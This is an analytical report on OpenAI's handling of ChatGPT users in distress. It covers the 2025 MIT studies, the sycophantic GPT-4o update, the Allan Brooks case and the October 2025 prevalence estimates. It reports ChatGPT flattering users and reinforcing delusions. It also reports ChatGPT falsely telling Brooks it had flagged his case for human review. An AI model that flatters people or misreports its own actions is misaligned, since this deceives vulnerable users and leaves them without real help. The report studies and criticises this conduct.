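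The remaining proposal is to let outsiders study the data. A company gains little by avoiding research on harm if a university can do that research instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks such as harm to minors. The Meta settlement is narrower and gives access only to its auditor.

Privacy is the main objection to giving outside researchers access to company data, and it is much stronger for chatbots than for Instagram. Researchers can learn a lot about Instagram from counts of likes and minutes of use. To find out whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion, somebody has to read the conversation, and removing the user's name does little to disguise a person who has described their marriage, job and diagnosis. Researchers could protect users better by working on the company's computers and taking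 away only totals. But the company would control which records they saw and which classifier sorted them, and researchers who never see unflagged chats can't tell how many cases the classifier missed.

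## ChatGPT in spring 2025: the MIT study, the GPT-4o update and the early warnings

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, describes that argument and the decisions OpenAI made in spring 2025. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. The Times is suing OpenAI, which is one reason to read the company's own accounts as well.

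### The Replika debate

In 2020 OpenAI sold other developers access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, remembers reading their posts.

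Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

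Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Plaintiffs' lawyers will want to use that statement, because negligence depends on foreseeable harm. But she said it in 2025, with hindsight, so the memos and chat messages from 2020 would be better evidence. Even those would show concern about a kind of harm rather than about ChatGPT itself. A company that had worried about companion apps might honestly have thought that an assistant for homework and emails didn't raise the same concern. Still, the debate gave OpenAI a good reason to check, and the company took about four years to do so.

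### What the classifiers and the survey found

In May 2024 OpenAI introduced advanced voice mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT. Outside testers thanked it more often than they had thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on the company's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

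*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of the study that used real conversations. The researchers built 25 classifiers by giving a language model part of a chat and a question about it, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If one of these gave a positive result, the program asked related, narrower questions. OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and no employee read any of the conversations.

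The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. The power users triggered every classifier more often, but even among the roughly 6,000 who chatted mostly in English, the majority rarely triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, and for a few people they made up more than half of their chats. Some users became more emotional with ChatGPT over the weeks, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives caused the change.

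OpenAI kept only the labels, not the chats, but it linked the labels to internal account identifiers so that it could follow people over time. In principle, it could have identified the accounts whose users were growing more attached. But it had validated the classifiers on only a small set of examples, and Phang and colleagues considered them suitable for describing groups rather than for judging individual conversations.

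In November 2024 OpenAI also surveyed users and got 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users gave similar answers to the rest but were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where advanced voice mode had first launched. Among the about 400 respondents who chatted mostly in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real.

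### The trial of 981 people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. Each person got one of three versions at random: text, a voice with a professional, distant manner, or a voice with a warmer, more expressive manner. Each was also asked to discuss a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked. That makes nine groups of about 109 people.

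The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate how much higher or lower a final score each factor was associated with, after adjusting for starting score, age and gender. The last three columns also adjust for time spent.

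| Outcome and scale | More time per day | Neutral voice rather than text | Engaging voice rather than text | Personal topics rather than open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | −0.05 | none reported | +0.03, possibly chance | none reported |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

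People who used voice did slightly better than those who used text, the opposite of what OpenAI's researchers had feared. The advantage faded among people who talked for longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. All of these differences are small, though most are unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all nine groups, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

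The finding that got the most attention, in the first column, was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising. Squaring that gives 0.047, so differences in time account for less than 5 percent of the variation in that change.

### Why heavy use does not show the cause

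The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but the participants chose how long to talk. A person who already saw few friends might well talk for longer, and people who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for some of this, but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably be lonelier by the fourth, and might also have spent more evenings with the chatbot.

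The study's measures also have weaknesses. People who use a chatbot heavily are likely to score higher on a questionnaire about excessive use, so the questionnaire itself produces part of the link between the two. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so any attachment formed in the first few days was included in the starting score and did not show up in the result.

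The trial's random assignment allows a rough check on whether time spent talking to ChatGPT is itself harmful. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42 percent more than the 4.35 minutes for those assigned text. If the extra time did harm, the voice group should have fared worse. It did not, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary the company published with MIT. This is weak evidence that time alone is harmless, because the difference was under two minutes a day and a pleasant voice may have benefits that offset any harm from talking longer.

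These findings are of little use for understanding the people who later got into serious trouble. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 27.65 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the four weeks. Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged in 2025, spent some 300 hours in one conversation over three or four weeks, so his daily average was nearly as high as that participant's total for the whole trial.

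### The reminder to take a break

The study led OpenAI's safety researchers to propose that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Three employees said that some of their colleagues doubted the findings, because the study had few participants and they considered its design loose. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, then added the reminders after reports came in of how badly some users had been affected.

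The sceptics had reason to question the evidence, since the heaviest tenth of users in the trial was only about 98 people and nobody had shown that long sessions caused the harm. But reminders are easy to add, and OpenAI could have used them to get the missing evidence. It could have shown them to a random half of the people in very long sessions and compared distress in the two halves to learn whether shorter sessions helped. Even if the reminders had achieved little, as the states said of Instagram's Take a Break, the result would have been useful.

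One ethical objection to such a test is that users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and should opt in, as Phang and colleagues wrote. This is a good principle, but it restrained only the researchers who wanted to measure wellbeing. The product team routinely tried out new personalities on users and measured whether people liked them.

Unlike Meta with Project Mercury, OpenAI published its results, on March 21, 2025. The summary began with the reassuring finding that emotional engagement was rare, and described the link between long daily use and worse outcomes as correlation rather than cause. Both statements were accurate, but "rare" referred to the share of conversations, and the same study had found that a small group of people accounted for much of the emotional use. Few people who talked to ChatGPT for ten hours a day would have seen the summary.

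### How version HH was chosen

By April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, its default model. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on small groups of users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

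HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25.

OpenAI explained itself a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its account of what was decided matches the Times's. Managers went with good test results despite the unease of some expert testers, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

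The two accounts differ over what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. Perhaps the team used other words at the time and the employees supplied the term afterwards, or perhaps the discussion never became a formal flag. The channel's messages would show which. OpenAI had actual knowledge of the behaviour it was about to release if somebody wrote "sycophantic" before April 25, but its knowledge was vaguer if the team wrote only that the tone was strange.

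OpenAI had less excuse for failing to test for sycophancy. Fortune pointed out that the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already instructed them not to flatter users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022. OpenAI had not made its research on emotional reliance part of its checks either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health.

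### What went wrong in training

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, engineers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update OpenAI added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

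The A/B test then repeated the mistake, because it also measured whether users liked the answers, and a model trained to please people will do well on that measure. The company overruled the staff who had talked to HH, although their judgment was the only check that did not depend on users' approval.

Some users noticed the flattery at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. This was a fast response. Merck took about four and a half years after the VIGOR results to withdraw Vioxx, though its evidence was much harder to interpret.

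### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to GG, a version from late March whose responses it described as more balanced. Yet after the failed update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. It was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, also reports that the restored model remained sycophantic.

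OpenAI withdrew the worst version of GPT-4o but kept one with a milder form of the same fault, and GPT-4o stayed the default until August. That may have been reasonable if the fault was only annoying, but OpenAI wrote in its statement of May 2 that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. From that date it can hardly argue that it had not thought of the connection.

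OpenAI also promised in May that problems with a model's personality or behaviour could now block its release, even if the only evidence was expert judgement. It added that people had begun using ChatGPT for very personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before and had not made a main focus. Six weeks earlier, it had published two papers about emotional use of ChatGPT.

### What reached OpenAI, and when

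| When | What arrived | Who received it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Replika users' distress; Krueger's tests | Safety and policy staff | Parted with Replika; banned adult content in 2021 |
| Autumn 2024 | Results from the classifiers, survey and trial | Safety researchers | Published them in March 2025; left the break reminder for months |
| March 2025 | Emails about revelatory conversations | Altman and other leaders | Altman asked deputies to look into them |
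| April 2025 | Objections to HH | Model Behavior and those deciding on the release | Released HH |
| Late April 2025 | Public complaints about flattery | The whole company | Withdrew HH and restored GG |
| Late May 2025 or after | Brooks's report of psychological harm | Customer support | Sent generic replies |

The emails in March came from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that this got the behaviour "on our radar". The chief executive was the first to hear of it, so senior management knew from the start. But most of these people were apparently delighted with ChatGPT, and it takes some experience to recognise a delighted email as a possible sign of mania.

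The emails are also a clue about timing. GG wasn't released until late March, so at least some of the strange conversations probably took place on an earlier version. OpenAI could have checked its logs to see when such conversations became common and which update came just before that.

Other people did complain, though not always to OpenAI. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman told the Federal Trade Commission that March that ChatGPT had advised her son, who was having a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication. The agency received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. A complaint to the agency doesn't prove that OpenAI heard of it.

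### Allan Brooks writes to support

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to ask everyday questions, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. Then it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that this mathematics exposed critical weaknesses in the internet, and that the world's fate depended on him. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) dates the change to May 2025. If that is right, the conversation took place after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

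Adler, who had left OpenAI by then, read the whole conversation, which is more than a million words long. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long extracts from his analysis. When Brooks realised what had happened, he first told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT said that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the case for human review. It had done none of this and had no means of doing so, as OpenAI confirmed when Adler asked. A user who believed those answers would have had no reason to write to anyone else.

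Brooks doubted them and wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described the delusions, offered the full transcripts, and said that the experience had severely affected him psychologically and that others might come to harm before they escaped. After an automated exchange, he got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He wrote back, "This is a serious report of psychological harm," and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about chatbots' mistakes. It suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down, which was the kind of data OpenAI had just blamed for HH.

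*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to Adler's findings by saying that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it treats people in distress. The response did not address the support desk. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and his *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT had been a useful tool for nearly two years before it changed without warning. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists his suit among those now before one court in San Francisco. OpenAI responded to the suit by calling the situation heartbreaking and saying that it was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*.

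### What OpenAI was not measuring

OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child sexual abuse material that spring, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations, so the company could not see how common the disturbing conversations were. Its A/B test did not compare distress between versions, and its checks before release did not measure flattery.

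OpenAI already had much of the technology it needed to detect delusions and suicidal intent. A few months earlier, it had run millions of automated checks for loneliness and dependence without anyone reading a chat. The five broad classifiers it used would not have been enough, since none was designed to find delusions or suicidal intent, but adding one mostly meant writing and testing another question. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, and that nobody had connected them to the rest of the safety system. His claim is about what the classifiers could detect, and doesn't show that OpenAI had run them on Brooks's conversation at the time.

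Without a count from OpenAI, the best figure came from journalists. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI. Readers can infer almost nothing about the rate among hundreds of millions of users from about fifty cases found by reporters, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI estimated the rates only after August and published them in October.

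### Which of these facts was a safety signal

The Replika debate concerned another company's app and a much older model, so it was not a safety signal about ChatGPT, though OpenAI should have learned from it where to look for harm. The rise in daily returns to HH was not a safety signal either, because people return to useful products as well as flattering ones.

The trial comes closer because it found a link between long use and emotional dependence, which was new information about ChatGPT. The cause was uncertain, but in drug safety that is the usual reason to investigate. The link alone would justify another study, and also a reminder to take a break, since that takes little effort to add.

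The March emails were probably a signal too, though a drug company might have rejected most of them. Under the international drug standard, a valid report needs an event, a product, a patient and a reporter, and a happy email about the secrets of the universe contains no obvious harmful event. But the same odd story from many strangers in one month is a cluster, and somebody with clinical training should have read the conversations behind it. Together, the emails and the trial, which OpenAI published the same month, seem enough to have required a proper investigation by the end of March, though they would not have required withdrawing a model.

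Model Behavior warned about the product before anyone had come to harm. The consumer-product rules would still count that warning, because they direct firms to weigh their own test results. After OpenAI itself connected sycophancy with mental health on May 2, it needed a better reason than mathematics scores for leaving GG in place, or at least a measurement showing that GG was safe enough.

Brooks's messages were the clearest case report, with all four elements and a description of the mechanism. One case can't establish a cause, but his closely matched the March emails, and anyone who had seen both would have noticed. The emails had gone to the chief executive's deputies, while his report went to a support desk. A drug company would have had to count its reporting deadline from the day the desk received his report, even if a contractor ran the desk.

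### Code Orange

In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Many users disliked GPT-5, saying that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing people it described as briefed on the decision, reported that this was partly because OpenAI found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. One man told the newspaper that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

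In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message and memo. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

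OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that it builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. The argument has some merit, and a target for daily users gives no direct reward for very long sessions, because each person counts once a day however long they stay. But this also means that the count is the same for a healthy habit and an unhealthy one. Brooks, for example, counted the same on each day that he believed he was saving the world as he did when he asked about the shepherd's pie.

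The memo contains no news of harm, so it is not a safety signal. Plaintiffs will use it to argue that OpenAI knew its safer model was less attractive to users and pushed for growth anyway. OpenAI can answer that a company may want both more customers and a safe product. That answer would be stronger if the memo had set a second limit, for instance that the share of users showing signs of emotional attachment, which OpenAI was estimating by then, must not rise.

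On December 1 Altman went further and declared a "code red", delaying work on advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI later said in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its daily and weekly users were still reaching all-time highs.

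## OpenAI's October 2025 figures on distress and emotional reliance

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of such problems in a given week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* converted the percentages into numbers, using the company's counts of 800 million weekly users and about 18 billion weekly messages.

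| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) | 9 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

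OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", and newspapers wrote that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, both of which are consistent with OpenAI's estimate.

Gizmodo added the three groups together and got nearly three million people, but OpenAI noted that some users show more than one sign. Depending on the overlap, the total could be as low as 1.2 million. The message counts are also imprecise because the percentages are rounded. Anything from 0.005 to 0.015 percent rounds to 0.01 percent, so the number of messages suggesting psychosis or mania, estimated at 1.8 million, could be anywhere from 0.9 million to 2.7 million.

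Dividing the number of messages with signs of psychosis or mania by the number of users who show those signs gives about three such messages per user each week. The average ChatGPT user sends 22 or 23 messages of all kinds a week. The average of three probably combines a few people in very long conversations with many who made a single odd remark.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Outside clinicians reviewed OpenAI's definitions, but the company published only short descriptions of them.

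Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to definitions the Australian Psychological Society gave alongside OpenAI's figures. OpenAI chose these two conditions because they are relatively common psychiatric emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense. It left out depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. Someone who has been severely depressed for months but never mentions suicide may therefore be missing from the table.

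The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who showed any sign of suicidal thinking, which is probably higher than 0.15 percent.

Emotional reliance means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It is the hardest of the three to recognise in a chat log, because a person who writes to ChatGPT every night may or may not have stopped seeing friends.

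OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating ChatGPT's answers as desirable or undesirable. This figure is not a check on the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians were not deciding whether users were ill.

Whether 71 percent is good agreement depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If each clinician approved 80 percent of the answers but picked them at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 71 percent would be barely better than chance. OpenAI called the agreement "fair" but did not publish the share of answers that clinicians approved, so readers can't work out how far it exceeded chance.

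### Counting something rare

OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, as doctors do when they test for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people.

An example with invented error rates shows how much this matters at 0.15 percent. Suppose that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users really are at risk, and that a classifier has a recall of 80 percent, so it flags 960,000 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 799,000 people. Its precision is then

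960,000 ÷ (960,000 + 799,000) ≈ 55 percent

and the share of users it flags is 0.22 percent, not 0.15. Small changes in the rate of false positives move both results a long way:

| Others wrongly flagged | False flags | Precision | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 399,000 | 71% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 799,000 | 55% | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 1,598,000 | 38% | 0.32% |

If OpenAI halved this classifier's false positives, the measured rate would fall by nearly a quarter even if users were no better off.

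A company that has measured these errors can correct for them, but OpenAI did not say whether it had done so. If 0.15 percent were the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unaffected users, the true share would be about 0.06 percent, or 500,000 people. If the classifier raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3 percent, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI called the numbers its "current best estimates" and warned that they might change materially, which is a reasonable warning at rates this low.

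### What the estimates leave open

Even a perfect count of distressed ChatGPT users would not show whether users are more distressed than other people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which reports that about one in eight Americans aged 18 to 25 (12.6 percent) seriously considered suicide during 2024. That is far above OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but it covers a year rather than a week, thoughts rather than plans, and one age group in one country. It also includes people who would not tell a chatbot about such thoughts. A fair comparison would require asking the same questions of similar people who do and don't use ChatGPT.

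The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress. OpenAI could have gotten some evidence on this by A/B testing the October 3 update and counting signs of distress in each group. The company reported how the model's answers had changed, but not how users were doing.

The figures also don't show what happened to users afterwards. A log ends when the user stops writing, and that user may have recovered, gone into hospital, switched to another chatbot or died. OpenAI could at least check whether the same accounts showed the same signs a week later. Without that check, nobody can turn the weekly figure into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people talk about suicide every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week. The difference matters because people in a short crisis need quite different help from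 people who are in despair all year.

### Fewer bad answers

OpenAI's headline estimate was that the October version of its model gave answers that fell short of the company's guidelines 65 to 80 percent less often than the August 15 version of GPT-5. It measured the change in three ways.

| Area | Bad answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Bad answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good answers on automated tests, August and October |
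|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvements. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and compared GPT-5 with the more sycophantic GPT-4o, so one might have expected a larger improvement. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's other estimates are inflated, because the clinicians' cases differed from ordinary conversations and the columns have different baselines.

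In the automated tests, another language model graded the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August model's low scores partly result from that choice, and a new model would probably have done somewhat better on those cases even if it were no safer overall. Testing on hard cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are, and OpenAI said that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported the 91 percent score as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time.

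The figures for real use matter most, but OpenAI left out the starting rate for them. If ChatGPT had answered 10 percent of the 9 million weekly messages about suicide badly in August, a 65 percent reduction would leave 315,000 bad answers a week. If it had answered 2 percent badly, 63,000 would remain. OpenAI must have estimated a rate for both versions to calculate the reduction. A court would learn more from those two rates than from the number of distressed users, because the rates measure what the product did rather than who was using it. Plaintiffs will presumably ask for them in discovery.

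Some outside evidence supports the claim that the model improved. The MIT lab that had studied emotional use of ChatGPT found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Platformer criticized one of OpenAI's own examples of a good answer. In the example, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, and ChatGPT gently recommends human company, then asks what makes talking to it easier or better. Platformer pointed out that this question invites a person who may be growing too attached to the chatbot to compliment it and keep talking.

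### The call for regular figures

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed Allan Brooks's conversation, responded in a New York Times essay the day after the estimates came out. In the essay, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints in shortened form, he called the statistics a small step and asked OpenAI to report on mental health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter. He noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly. His main complaint was that OpenAI had left out earlier figures, so nobody could judge whether matters had improved.

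Adler was right about this. Altman had said the problem was mitigated, but an estimate from a single week can't show a change. The reduction in bad answers is evidence of progress, but it covers less than two months and doesn't show whether fewer people were in trouble.

A fixed schedule would also stop a company from choosing when to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". OpenAI's subtitle, for instance, gives the 65 to 80 percent reduction but not the 1.2 million people.

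OpenAI's best argument for caution is that its definitions, measuring tools and users all keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If a better classifier detected more suicidal users, a newspaper could easily report a surge. But statisticians routinely handle such changes, and OpenAI could do so by running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months, or by applying the new one to a stored sample of old chats. It had already done something similar when it ran its tests on emotional reliance and mental health on the August model, which it had released before those tests existed.

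OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it gave no new prevalence estimate. At the October rate of 0.15 percent, 900 million users would mean 1.35 million people, but OpenAI did not say whether that rate had held.

### The advisers and adult mode

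When OpenAI published the October estimates, it also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on models before release. It confirmed when it released GPT-5.1 that both were now part of its safety review.

Meanwhile, the company was planning a feature likely to make some users more attached to ChatGPT. Altman had promised in October that verified adults could have erotic conversations with it, which OpenAI's rules for developers had banned since 2021. Adler, who led product safety at the time of the ban, wrote that the main worry then was how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, rather than the erotica itself.

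In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, eight outside experts it had chosen, about its planned "adult mode". The Wall Street Journal reported that the members objected unanimously. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, they warned that erotica could lead people into unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would almost certainly find a way to use the mode. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

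The advisers had good reason to worry about minors. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-checking system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, which would have let those minors use the erotic mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that safety problems remained unresolved inside the company. Futurism reported that OpenAI told the Journal it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

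Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive who led product policy, also raised concerns about adult mode and lost her job soon after. According to TechRadar, the company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false".

On March 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT's adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups, while Business Today (2026) also mentions a wish to focus on core products. OpenAI confirmed the project was on hold. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research first because it lacked hard data on how intimate chats affect people.

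Outsiders can't tell how much the advisers' objection influenced that decision. But it is much more specific evidence of what OpenAI knew than the estimate that 0.15 percent of users are heavily attached to ChatGPT. The advisers warned OpenAI about a particular feature, at a particular briefing, before any user had tried it. If OpenAI had gone ahead and someone had come to harm, a plaintiff's lawyer would probably have asked about that briefing first.

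### From a percentage to a person

When the October estimates came out, Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to connect a user with an emergency contact or a hotline. He also thought ChatGPT might respond better if it remembered earlier conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced versions of both ideas.

The first, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult user nominate a friend, relative or carer, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree it looks serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message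 contains no part of the chat.

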